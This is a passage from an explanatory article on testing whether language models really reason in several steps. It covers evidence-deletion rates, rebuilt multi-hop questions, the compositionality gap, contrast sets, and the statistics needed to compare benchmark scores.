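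A model can still rule out Ferrand and guess between the other two. It will then answer "Lindholm" half the time, so its BNR for this step can't rise above about 50%. With three more people like Lund, five people would have no film, and the limit would be 80%. If a model answers "Lindholm" and "Carrow" about equally often across many such items, it is probably guessing. If it finds the right city well over half the time, some other clue is still in the text.

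### Rebuilding the questions

After the audit, Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that each step would matter. They first renamed the entities so that a model could not recall the answer. They also split some facts into two statements that are useful only together. For instance, a fact about which museum displays a manuscript might become one statement that the manuscript is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue and another that the venue for entry E7 is Harbor Museum.

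They then added a complete rival path for every step. In their example, the question asks which museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. A model has to use the family relationship to choose between the museums. Language models wrote the new sentences into the original paragraphs, and a series of checks screened for missing facts, unclear references and unintended right answers. Two annotators, with a third settling disagreements, accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. The other two each had a pronoun that referred to the wrong person.

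Average BNR rose from 27.4% on the original questions to 94.4% on the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt questions were harder, but the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly with the full text. When they got one wrong, they gave the exact endpoint of a planned rival path about two thirds of the time.

The BNR values before and after the rebuild aren't directly comparable, because the model answers a different set of questions correctly each time. The rebuilt set might have kept only the questions on which the model happened to rely on the evidence. To check, Tao and colleagues recalculated both rates using only the questions that a model answered correctly in both versions (482 to 599 of the 790). BNR still rose by 66.6 to 69.7 points.

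They also fixed the set of questions before testing any deletions, so the deletion results could not affect which questions counted toward the 94.4%. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) instead used deletion to select questions for its benchmark, WebDetective. In one question, the model must name the father of the footballer Kane Cornes. The supplied evidence leads from Cornes to a brother, then to the brother's stepmother and finally to her husband. A question passed the automatic filter only if a large Qwen model could not answer it from memory, could answer it with all the evidence, and failed whenever any one piece was missing. People then checked the remaining questions. This is a good way to remove weak questions, but it guarantees a BNR of 100% for the model that did the filtering, at least on the same runs. A model with different knowledge could have a much lower rate, so it needs its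 own deletion test.

Tao and colleagues repeated their method on two other sources. For 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%. FRAMES does not mark the steps, so a language model had to infer them, and some of the very low starting figures may reflect badly chosen steps as well as recall. For 216 questions built from LongBench v2, a set of questions about very long documents, BNR was 96.5–98.1%. However, the three models answered only 27–41% of these questions correctly with the full text, so each rate is based on fewer than 90 questions.

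For long documents without marked evidence, a cruder test deletes a random stretch covering 20% of the text. If a question depends on a single place, a correct answer should survive three such deletions about half the time (0.8³ = 51.2%). On a sample of the original LongBench v2 questions, 75% to 82% of the correct answers survived all three. Many of those questions probably didn't depend on any one passage, although lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions would have raised the figure. This test can suggest that a benchmark has redundant evidence, but it can't show which steps a model needs.

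### Separating difficulty from dependence

A question can become harder without forcing a model to use every step. Adding pages of noise, for example, would lower accuracy but leave the old shortcut working. To measure the effect of each change, Tao and colleagues made the changes separately to 73 of the MuSiQue questions. They used two kinds of rival path. A strict path departs from the right one only at the step under test. If that step is about who wrote a manuscript, the rival path might involve someone who translated one. A flexible path may depart at a later step instead. The table shows averages in percent.

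| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and rewritten evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible rivals | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict rivals | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

For the current models, adding either kind of rival path to the renamed questions raised BNR by almost 30 points and lowered accuracy by only three to five points. For the earlier models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, the rival paths caused most of the drop in accuracy. These models answered too few questions correctly for their BNR to be useful, so their lower scores show only that the questions had become harder.

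The figure of 57.9% is less impressive than it seems, because a model gets credit for the last step almost automatically. When the answer is an invented name, deleting the evidence for the last step removes the only text that contains it. A model that returns the only city in the two-sentence *Glass Harbor* text fails without Fact 2 and succeeds without Fact 1, so it gets a BNR of 50% even though it ignores the director. On the ablation's mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions, a model that used only the last step would get about 41%.

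If the models lost their answer every time a last step was deleted, a BNR of 57.9% would mean that they lost it after only about 30% of the deletions of earlier steps. With both kinds of rival present, they would have lost it after about 85%. By this rough calculation, renaming mainly stopped the models from recalling the final answer, and it was mostly the rivals that made the models need the earlier steps. An evaluator should therefore report BNR for each step as well as the average.

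### Limits of deletion

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that even a high BNR does not show that the model used the hop internally. A model that only matches words between sentences would stop answering "Lindholm" if either fact were deleted, so its BNR would be 100% although it never represented Mara Voss as the director.

A low BNR is ambiguous in a different way. A model may follow both steps when it has all the facts and fall back on elimination or memory when one is missing. A person who already knew who directed a famous film would do the same. Deleting a fact then shows that the model can find the answer another way, which is a reason to distrust the question as a test of reasoning. It doesn't show that the model answered that way when it had the full text.

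The result also depends on what is deleted. In the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, Tao and colleagues removed the whole paragraph that held a step's evidence. If they had split that evidence into two statements in the same paragraph, both were deleted together, so the test can't show whether the model needed each of them. If the paragraph also contained part of a rival path, that part was deleted too, so the versions with and without the paragraph differed in more than the step being tested.

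Most of the BNR figures come from one run with the full text and one for each deletion, so some answers may have changed by chance. The rebuilt questions also use invented people and planned chains of facts. A model that needs every step in such a text may still skip steps in an ordinary one, where some of the facts were in its training data and the text repeats others.

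## Asking the sub-questions separately

BNR leaves out the questions that a model gets wrong with the full text, so it can't show why the model failed on them. The model may have missed a fact, or it may have found both facts and failed to connect them. An evaluator can often tell these two failures apart by asking about each step separately. For *Glass Harbor*, the sub-questions are "Who directed *Glass Harbor*?" and "Where was Mara Voss born?"

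A person can write the sub-questions, or a program can draft them for a person to check, as in the work of Geva and colleagues. The model then answers the full question and each part in separate conversations, with the same text each time. If it answered the parts first in the same conversation, it could read "Mara Voss" in its own earlier reply, which would amount to writing out a step. The second sub-question should name the right director even when the model got the first sub-question wrong, so that one mistake doesn't count twice.

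### Four possible outcomes

The table sorts the results for 200 two-step questions. The counts are invented.

| Full question | Sub-questions | Likely explanation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | The model combined the facts, or a shortcut worked | 108 |
| Right | At least one wrong | A shortcut, or a faulty sub-question | 27 |
| Wrong | Both right | A failure to combine the facts | 42 |
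| Wrong | At least one wrong | A missing or misread fact | 23 |

Two rates summarise the second and third rows:

- Right answers with a failed part: 27 / (108 + 27) = 20%.
- Wrong answers despite knowing both parts: 42 / (108 + 42) = 28%.

Researchers call the second rate the compositionality gap. Its denominator is the 150 questions on which the model knew both parts. Dividing by the model's 65 wrong answers instead shows that 65% of its errors look like failures to combine the two parts. Published figures use both denominators, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

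This imaginary model correctly answers 72% of the full questions when it knows both parts, and 54% (27 of 50) when it doesn't. If it usually needed the parts to reach the answer, the second figure should be close to the rate it would get by guessing.

Average scores can hide both failures to combine facts and right answers given despite a failed part. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chains pairs of school mathematics problems and multiplies a model's accuracies on the two parts to get its expected accuracy on the whole. If our model got 165 of the first parts and 170 of the second right, its expected accuracy would be 0.825 × 0.85, or about 70%, close to its actual accuracy of 67.5%. The model would seem to combine facts almost perfectly, because the 27 right answers with a failed part offset most of the 42 failures to combine. An evaluator who has the individual answers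 should therefore use the four cells.

### Right answers with a failed part

*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) ran this test on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. A program split each question in two and picked out the bridge entity, and people corrected the results. One system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. It correctly answered "1999", but when asked which film that was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the band's name.

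By exact match, the three systems tested got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. Some of those failures were only differences in wording, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". A looser rule that accepted most such answers lowers the range to about 38% to 49%. The table gives the four cells under the looser rule, as percentages of all questions.

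| System | Full right, parts right | Full right, a part wrong | Full wrong, parts right | Full wrong, a part wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 36.3 | 34.8 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| DecompRC | 47.4 | 29.6 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| CogQA | 40.9 | 26.0 | 4.5 | 28.6 |

Tang and colleagues concluded that the systems had learned to answer without going through the steps. That fits the cases where only the first part failed, but more than half of DFGN's failures involved the second part, which has the same answer as the full question. Skipping the first step can't explain those failures. DFGN may just have handled short questions badly, since it scored 72.0 F1 on the full questions and 60.8 on the second parts. Geva and colleagues saw a similar drop in one model when they cut DROP questions down to fewer steps. TASE, the specialised model, lost almost 50 F1 points, while UnifiedQA did at least as well on the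 shortened questions as on the originals.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) reused these sub-questions with a newer model, Gemma 3 27B, after discarding every question that its models could answer without one of the two documents. When Gemma answered the full question correctly in English, it got at least one sub-question wrong about 12% of the time. This is lower than the older figures but isn't directly comparable with them, because the filter had removed many of the questions that could be answered by a shortcut.

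When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, Gemma got the first sub-question wrong and the second right in 33% of the cases where its final answer was correct. Meng and colleagues found that it had still used the first document. They erased words from the documents and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had passed both. A model can apparently use a document to reach an answer without being able to name the bridge entity when asked. Failing a sub-question is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't prove one, and deleting the first fact is a good way to check.

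### Knowing the parts but failing the whole

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 models to answer, from memory, two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the gap was no smaller in larger models.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models. Their four tasks included finding the birth year of a book's author and the Spanish for a word's opposite. This time size helped, up to a point. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not improve between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering.

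Longer questions have a similar gap. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step multiple-choice questions with an answer for every step, which trained reviewers checked. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that a group of seven can form. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

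When models got all four sub-questions right, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning. With written reasoning, they scored 21.9 points higher. Each question has four options, so both scores include lucky guesses. A model that combined the facts 47% of the time and guessed at random the rest of the time would score about 60%. The average also includes models that didn't answer directly. When told to give no explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote 611 tokens on average, while GPT-5.4 wrote 13.

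The last step was the hardest even when asked separately. When answering directly, GPT-5.4 got 66% of the fourth parts right and 84% to 87% of each of the others. Mistakes in earlier answers explain little of this, because the average error rate on the fourth part was 28.3% when models received the right earlier answers and 33.0% when they had to use their own. However, the fourth part in the example asks which Irish party began 35 years before 1968, so the model has to subtract and then recall a date. When a sub-question contains two steps, a failure to combine them can look like a missing fact.

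An evaluator can also give the model the answers to the parts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, with 354 mathematics problems and six models that could write out their solutions. On 33% to 48% of the problems, a model solved every step they tested but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts, even when given the steps and their answers. After they removed likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. They had chosen problems on which a small Qwen model showed this pattern, so these shares don't apply to mathematics problems in general. They also left out the final step, because its answer would have given away the solution, so some of the failures may come from a hard final step.

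Wrong answers can also be informative. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models could recall nearly every fact in 20 two-step chains but answered only 11 to 14 of the full questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the models completed the first step and stopped.

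### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reproduced the gap in a small model trained from scratch, which let the researchers control everything it had learned. They trained it on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities and on two-step questions built from 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

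The model learned all the single facts almost perfectly. It also learned to answer new two-step questions if the training questions had used the second fact, including many whose first fact came from the 5% that the training questions had not used. But when the second fact came from that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's lower and upper layers.

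A model can answer "Where was Mara Voss born?" and still be unable to use the birthplace as the second step of a longer question. If large language models behave in the same way, a compositionality gap may partly reflect which facts their training data combined, and a gap measured on one set of facts may not hold for another. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2 and found that size alone didn't remove the problem. The models answered 93% to 94% of one-step questions but only 1% of two-step ones, even after fine-tuning that included two-step questions.

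### What can mislead

A sub-question can be ambiguous if it leaves out information that the full question contained. If *Glass Harbor* had a remake and the full question gave the year, "Who directed *Glass Harbor*?" would have two right answers. "Where was Mara Voss born?" doesn't ask for a city, as the full question did, so a model that replies with a country hasn't made a mistake. To catch these problems, someone who hasn't seen the full question should try to answer each sub-question before the model does.

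A model may recall a fact when asked in one wording but not in another, so one right answer doesn't show that it can recall the fact reliably. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models on the order of historical events and asked for each fact in several wordings. Of the cases in which a model had answered every sub-question correctly, 15% to 44% failed this stricter check. Excluding them lowered the overall rate of apparent failures to combine facts by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Of the 251 failures that remained, 28% were problems with scoring or format. The wording of the full question also matters, so an evaluator should vary it too.

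A model could answer both sub-questions correctly without using those answers to answer the full question. Given only Facts 1 and 2, it could answer every "who" question with the only person and every "where" or "which city" question with the only city, and get both sub-questions and the full question right. Adding the *Glass Orchard* chain makes this harder, but a model could still answer each sub-question properly and take a shortcut on the full question. The 108 questions in the first row of the invented table therefore need a further test, such as deleting Fact 1 or changing the director.

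### Facts in the text or in memory

The facts should be in the text if the model will work from documents, or if the evaluator wants to rule out recall. The evaluator can then use fictional names and edit the facts for the other tests. If users will ask questions without providing documents, the test should rely on the model's memory. The sub-questions are then essential, because a wrong answer to the full question may only mean that the model never learned one of the facts.

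Memory tests need facts that the model already knows, so Yu and colleagues had to leave out their fictional families. Researchers can train a model on invented facts, but this may change the result. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two facts learned this way but could combine one such fact with one they already knew. With real facts, models may instead succeed through direct associations, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues had to screen out.

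Results on facts recalled from memory don't carry over to facts supplied in the prompt. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% when a run of meaningless numbers followed the question and 46% when it didn't, though Greenblatt couldn't entirely rule out hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Opus 4.5 did worse. But when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly. It only had to match entries between tables, which is easier than reading ordinary prose.

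Putting the facts in the text doesn't always help much. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the facts for 165 questions about fictional families, places and numbers. It answered all the sub-questions correctly for only 36 of them, and got most of those 36 full questions wrong. The paper reports a failure rate of 88.9%, but its results by question type add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%.

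## Scoring the tests and comparing models

That 78% comes from only 36 questions, and another 36 of the same kind could easily have given 65% or 85%. All the tests so far produce a percentage like this. Before comparing models, an evaluator has to know what each percentage measures and how much of it could be luck.

### Accuracy and consistency

An evaluator can score contrast sets by average accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, or by consistency, the share of sets it gets entirely right. The gap between the two scores depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model gets 80% of the items right in sets of four. If its errors are independent, it passes about 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the sets. If it gets every set either entirely right or entirely wrong, consistency is also 80%. If no set contains more than one error, the 80 errors in 100 sets fall in 80 different sets, and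 consistency is only 20%.

For accuracy *a* and *k* items per set, consistency is *a*^*k* if errors are independent. The lowest possible consistency is 1 − *k*(1 − *a*), or zero if that is negative, and the highest is *a*. The table shows these values for an accuracy of 80%.

| Items per set | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% |
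| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 33% | 80% |

If a model's errors were independent, its consistency would be *a*^*k*. Some texts are harder than others, which makes errors cluster and pushes consistency above that value. A shortcut pushes consistency below it if the edits make the shortcut fail on some items of every set. For example, the rule that returns the first city gets half of each *Glass Harbor* set right, so its consistency is zero, compared with 6% for independent errors. A consistency well below *a*^*k* is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut.

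The table also shows why a report has to give the set size. The DROP sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote each contain the original item plus about 1.5 edited ones, so the 39.0% consistency on those sets isn't comparable with a figure for sets of four. An evaluator could cut the larger sets down to compare the two, but should keep items with different right answers. "Lindholm" is the right answer to two of the four *Glass Harbor* items, so a model that always answers "Lindholm" would pass a pair made of those two.

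### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions that somebody could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the size of this effect. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent sets, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and the 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times with new sets, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. A consistency of 39% on 300 sets has a margin of about 5.5 points either way. For 59% on 70 sets, the margin is about 11.5 points.

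The "true rate" here is the model's rate on all questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from accuracy on the benchmark's own fixed questions. An evaluator who only wants to know how a model does on these 300 sets can ignore the chance involved in selecting them, which makes the interval narrower. But a claim that a model skips hops usually concerns more than these 300 sets, so it needs the wider interval.

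The formula works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. If a model passes 20 sets out of 20, the formula even gives a margin of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

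(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 20 passes out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%. For the 28 failures out of 36, it gives 62% to 88%.

### Resampling whole sets

Consistency gives one result per set, so the formulas above apply directly as long as the sets are independent. Average accuracy needs more care, because the items within a set share a text and most of their wording. In the extreme case, a model gets all four items in each set right or all four wrong, and the 1,200 items in 300 sets carry no more information than 300 items would. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is then 4.5 points, but an evaluator who treated the items as independent would report 2.3.

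Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. If *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score on item *i* of set *c*, *s̄* the average score and *n* the number of items, then

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) )² ).

The formula for clustered standard errors adds up the deviations within each set of related questions before squaring them, so errors that occur together increase the standard error. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the ordinary formula.

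Resampling, or bootstrapping, does the same without a formula. A program draws 300 sets at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and keeps all the items in each one. It calculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Drawing single items would break up the sets and make the range too narrow. If several sets use the same passage, the program should draw passages instead.

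Tao and colleagues did this for BNR with 10,000 draws, keeping each question's full-text and deletion results together. In every draw, they also recounted the questions the model had first answered correctly, because that number is partly luck too. But Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gave intervals that were too narrow when tests were small. Tao and colleagues' interval of 93.1% to 99.4% for one model's BNR on long documents comes from about 58 questions, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.

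Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper itself resamples each question together with its paraphrases. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired intervals from a table of item scores, so evaluators don't have to write the code themselves.

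### Comparing two models on the same sets

Suppose Model A passes 135 of 300 sets (45%) and Model B passes 117 (39%). Treating these as two separate tests gives a difference of 6.0 points with a margin of 7.9, which could easily be chance. But both models took the same sets, and the counts for each set say more (the numbers are invented):

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 99 | 36 |
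| **A fails** | 18 | 147 |

A paired comparison gives each set a score of 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. The average of the 300 scores is still 6.0 points, but their standard error gives a margin of only 4.8 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points and excludes zero. Pairing is more precise because sets that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. The same method works for one model under two conditions, such as the *Glass Harbor* text with a broken rival chain and with a complete one.

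An evaluator can also plan the size of the test this way. To detect a true difference of *δ* with 80% probability, the number of sets has to be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V* / *δ*²,

where *V* is the variance of the paired scores. In this example *V* is about 0.18, so a 6-point difference takes about 390 sets and a 3-point difference about 1,570. The 623 DROP sets by Gardner and colleagues would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between two models like these.

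With many models, some differences will look real by chance. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, and if all were equally good, about six pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two models, starting with a single test of whether any of them differ.

### Questions first answered correctly

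Deletion tests need another adjustment because BNR covers only the questions that a model first answered correctly. Two models' BNRs may therefore be based on different questions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, half of them with a shortcut. For both models, deleting a fact makes a correct answer wrong 20% of the time on questions with a shortcut and 90% of the time on the others. Model A correctly answers all 50 questions with a shortcut and 30 of the others, so its BNR is (50 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.9)/80, or 46%. Model B correctly answers 45 with a shortcut and 5 without, so its BNR is (45 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9)/50, or 27%. The models are equally sensitive to deletion on each type of question, but Model A seems to depend far more on the evidence because a larger share of its correct answers are to questions without a shortcut.

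The remedy is to recalculate both rates on the common subset, the questions that both models first answered correctly. If Model A correctly answered all 50 questions that Model B did, both models have a BNR of 27% on those 50. The compositionality gap must also be calculated on a common subset, because models know different facts.

The common subset here has 50 questions, compared with 80 for Model A, and 45 of them are easy questions with a shortcut. Using it makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how either model behaves on hard questions. An evaluator should report the subset's results and size next to the ordinary figures. Using a common subset sometimes makes little difference. It changed the rise in BNR by only about one point when Tao and colleagues compared their rebuilt questions with the originals.

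### Repeated runs

Most models generate text partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends running each item several times.

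Tao and colleagues ran 16 models three times on their 216 long-document questions. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Kimi K3 in the first and third runs, by 53.7% to 52.8% and 55.1% to 50.9%. Kimi K3 won the second run by 59.7% to 49.1%, which put it ahead on average. A single run could therefore have ranked either model higher.

Averaging over runs reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a point. In an example by Miller, in which the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were selected. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and in a similar example it makes the model either always pass or always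 fail each question, which leaves the score as uncertain as a single run at the normal temperature.

The rule for combining runs strongly affects consistency. Suppose a model gets each item right 90% of the time, independently, in sets of four. Scoring each run separately and averaging gives a consistency of 66%. Taking the majority answer from three runs gives 89%, and requiring all three runs to be right gives 28%. The average is usually the best choice because it reflects what a user who asks once will get. The evaluator should fix the rule in advance.

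Random variation in a model's answers also inflates BNR. A model that answers a question correctly in nine runs out of ten will fail one time in ten after a first success, even with the full text. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, models lost 7% to 10% of their correct answers when Tao and colleagues deleted only irrelevant text, and some of that loss was probably due to chance. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the model twice on the full text, selecting the questions it answered correctly the first time, and counting how many it fails the second time.

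### Guessing and answer format

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. On *Glass Harbor* sets of four, a model that picks one of the two cities at random has 50% accuracy and 6% consistency. On pairs, its consistency is 25%. In a deletion test with four answer options, a model that needs the missing fact can still guess correctly a quarter of the time, which limits its BNR to about 75%.

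Answer options can also help models in ways that a correction for guessing misses. Tao and colleagues asked their long-document questions with and without options, using the endpoints of rival chains as the wrong options. All 16 models scored higher with options, by 9 to 27 points. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 52.6% without options. Random guesses on the questions it missed would have raised this to about 64%, but it scored 79.6% with options. Checking four candidates against the text is probably easier than finding the answer without them. The two formats ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

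### Judges and answer keys

Open answers are harder to score because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Many evaluators therefore use an automatic judge, a second language model that compares each answer with the reference. Tao and colleagues accepted exact matches and sent only the remaining answers to a judge, which gave the judge fewer chances to make mistakes. The International Network advises checking a judge against human decisions on a representative sample.

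Even a good judge can distort consistency scores. If it wrongly rejects 3% of right answers, a perfect model passes only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of sets of four answers. In a deletion test, each wrong rejection makes a step look more necessary than it is. The judge also needs a rule for replies like "The text doesn't say, but it may be Lindholm", which are common when evidence is missing.

Sometimes the reference answer is faulty. In a sample of 80 questions, Tao and colleagues read those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and removed seven as faulty. One asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models named Mahmoud Mirza, but the reference answer listed only Ahmad Shah Qajar. This check misses faulty questions on which the models happen to agree with the reference answer.

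### Leaked items

A published test may leak into a model's training data. If only the original items leaked, the model may answer them from memory, and the drop in its score on the edited items partly measures that memory. If whole sets leaked, the measured consistency may be too high. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on a test, so a leak can be mistaken for progress. An evaluator can keep some sets private, or write new ones by the same rules and check whether scores fall. A NIST testing programme hides its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it starts with models that process images.

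Evaluators can cause a similar problem by adjusting the prompt until scores on the test improve. The International Network recommends adjusting it on separate items. For contrast sets, this means using whole sets that are not in the test, because a prompt adjusted on one version of *Glass Harbor* has in effect been adjusted on all four.

### What a report should contain

Many published results lack even basic statistics. A blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and that error bars often have no label to show what they represent. For a reader to check a test of multi-step reasoning, the report should give:

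- the claim under test, the rules for writing and checking the items, and the items themselves or a sample if the rest must stay private;
- the exact model version, the provider, the date, the full prompt, and the temperature and reasoning settings;
- the number of sets and of items per set, with accuracy, consistency and the score that guessing would earn;
- the confidence level of each interval, the method behind it, and whether the evaluator resampled items, sets or passages;
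- for two models, the paired difference with its interval, and the number of sets that only one of them passed;
- for deletion tests, the accuracy with the full text, the number of questions first answered correctly, the BNR for each step, the result of the control deletion, and the size and results of any common subset;
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them;
- the scoring rule, the judge's model and prompt, how often it agreed with people, and every excluded item with the reason;
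- the date the items became public, and which items the evaluator used to adjust the prompt;
- every answer from every run, so that a reader can recalculate the scores and make a paired comparison with another model.

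## What a pass or a failure establishes

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". Passing a set can't confirm an ability, because nobody can write out and label every small edit to a test item. A consistency score is therefore an upper limit. If the evaluator adds a fifth item to a *Glass Harbor* set, a model that passed the first four may now fail, but one that already failed will still fail. Gardner and colleagues note that ordinary test sets have the same weakness.

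A failure can be very informative. One of the ten contrast sets built by Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. The parser had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "talks" describes the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser's scores on 150 such pairs work out to 97 correct originals and 69 correct edited sentences, but only 26 pairs with both correct. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both right in about 45 pairs. Instead, it got exactly one right in 114. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed preference for one verb or noun, and that the words after "with" almost never changed its analysis.

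### What a failed baseline leaves open

A low score from a partial-input baseline does not rule out shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that some shortcuts are visible only in the full input.

They altered SNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The two code words together gave away the label:

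| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | True | Neither | False |
| **C in the premise** | False | True | Neither |
| **E in the premise** | Neither | False | True |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the code word from one sentence gives a model no information about the label. With both sentences, a model can get every label right from the two code words alone.

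Feng and colleagues also found a natural shortcut of this kind in the original SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly answered that the hypothesis was false. The word "camera" would not help a person, but children near cameras were often smiling in the training data.

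A baseline that reads one sentence at a time would also miss the *Glass Harbor* shortcut of finding the title and returning the next city, because no single sentence reveals the answer. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut, but someone had to think of the shortcut first. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every shortcut, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solved the task.

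### How much a pass is worth

Taken literally, "only negative predictive power" would mean that a pass tells the evaluator nothing. That is too strong, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to work step by step or to use a shortcut. Models that work step by step pass a certain test 90% of the time, and models that use a shortcut pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it works step by step:

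(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

Now suppose half of the shortcut models have learned the pattern behind the edits, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar items, and these models pass 80% of the time. Shortcut models as a group then pass 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that a model reasons in several steps to only 67%.

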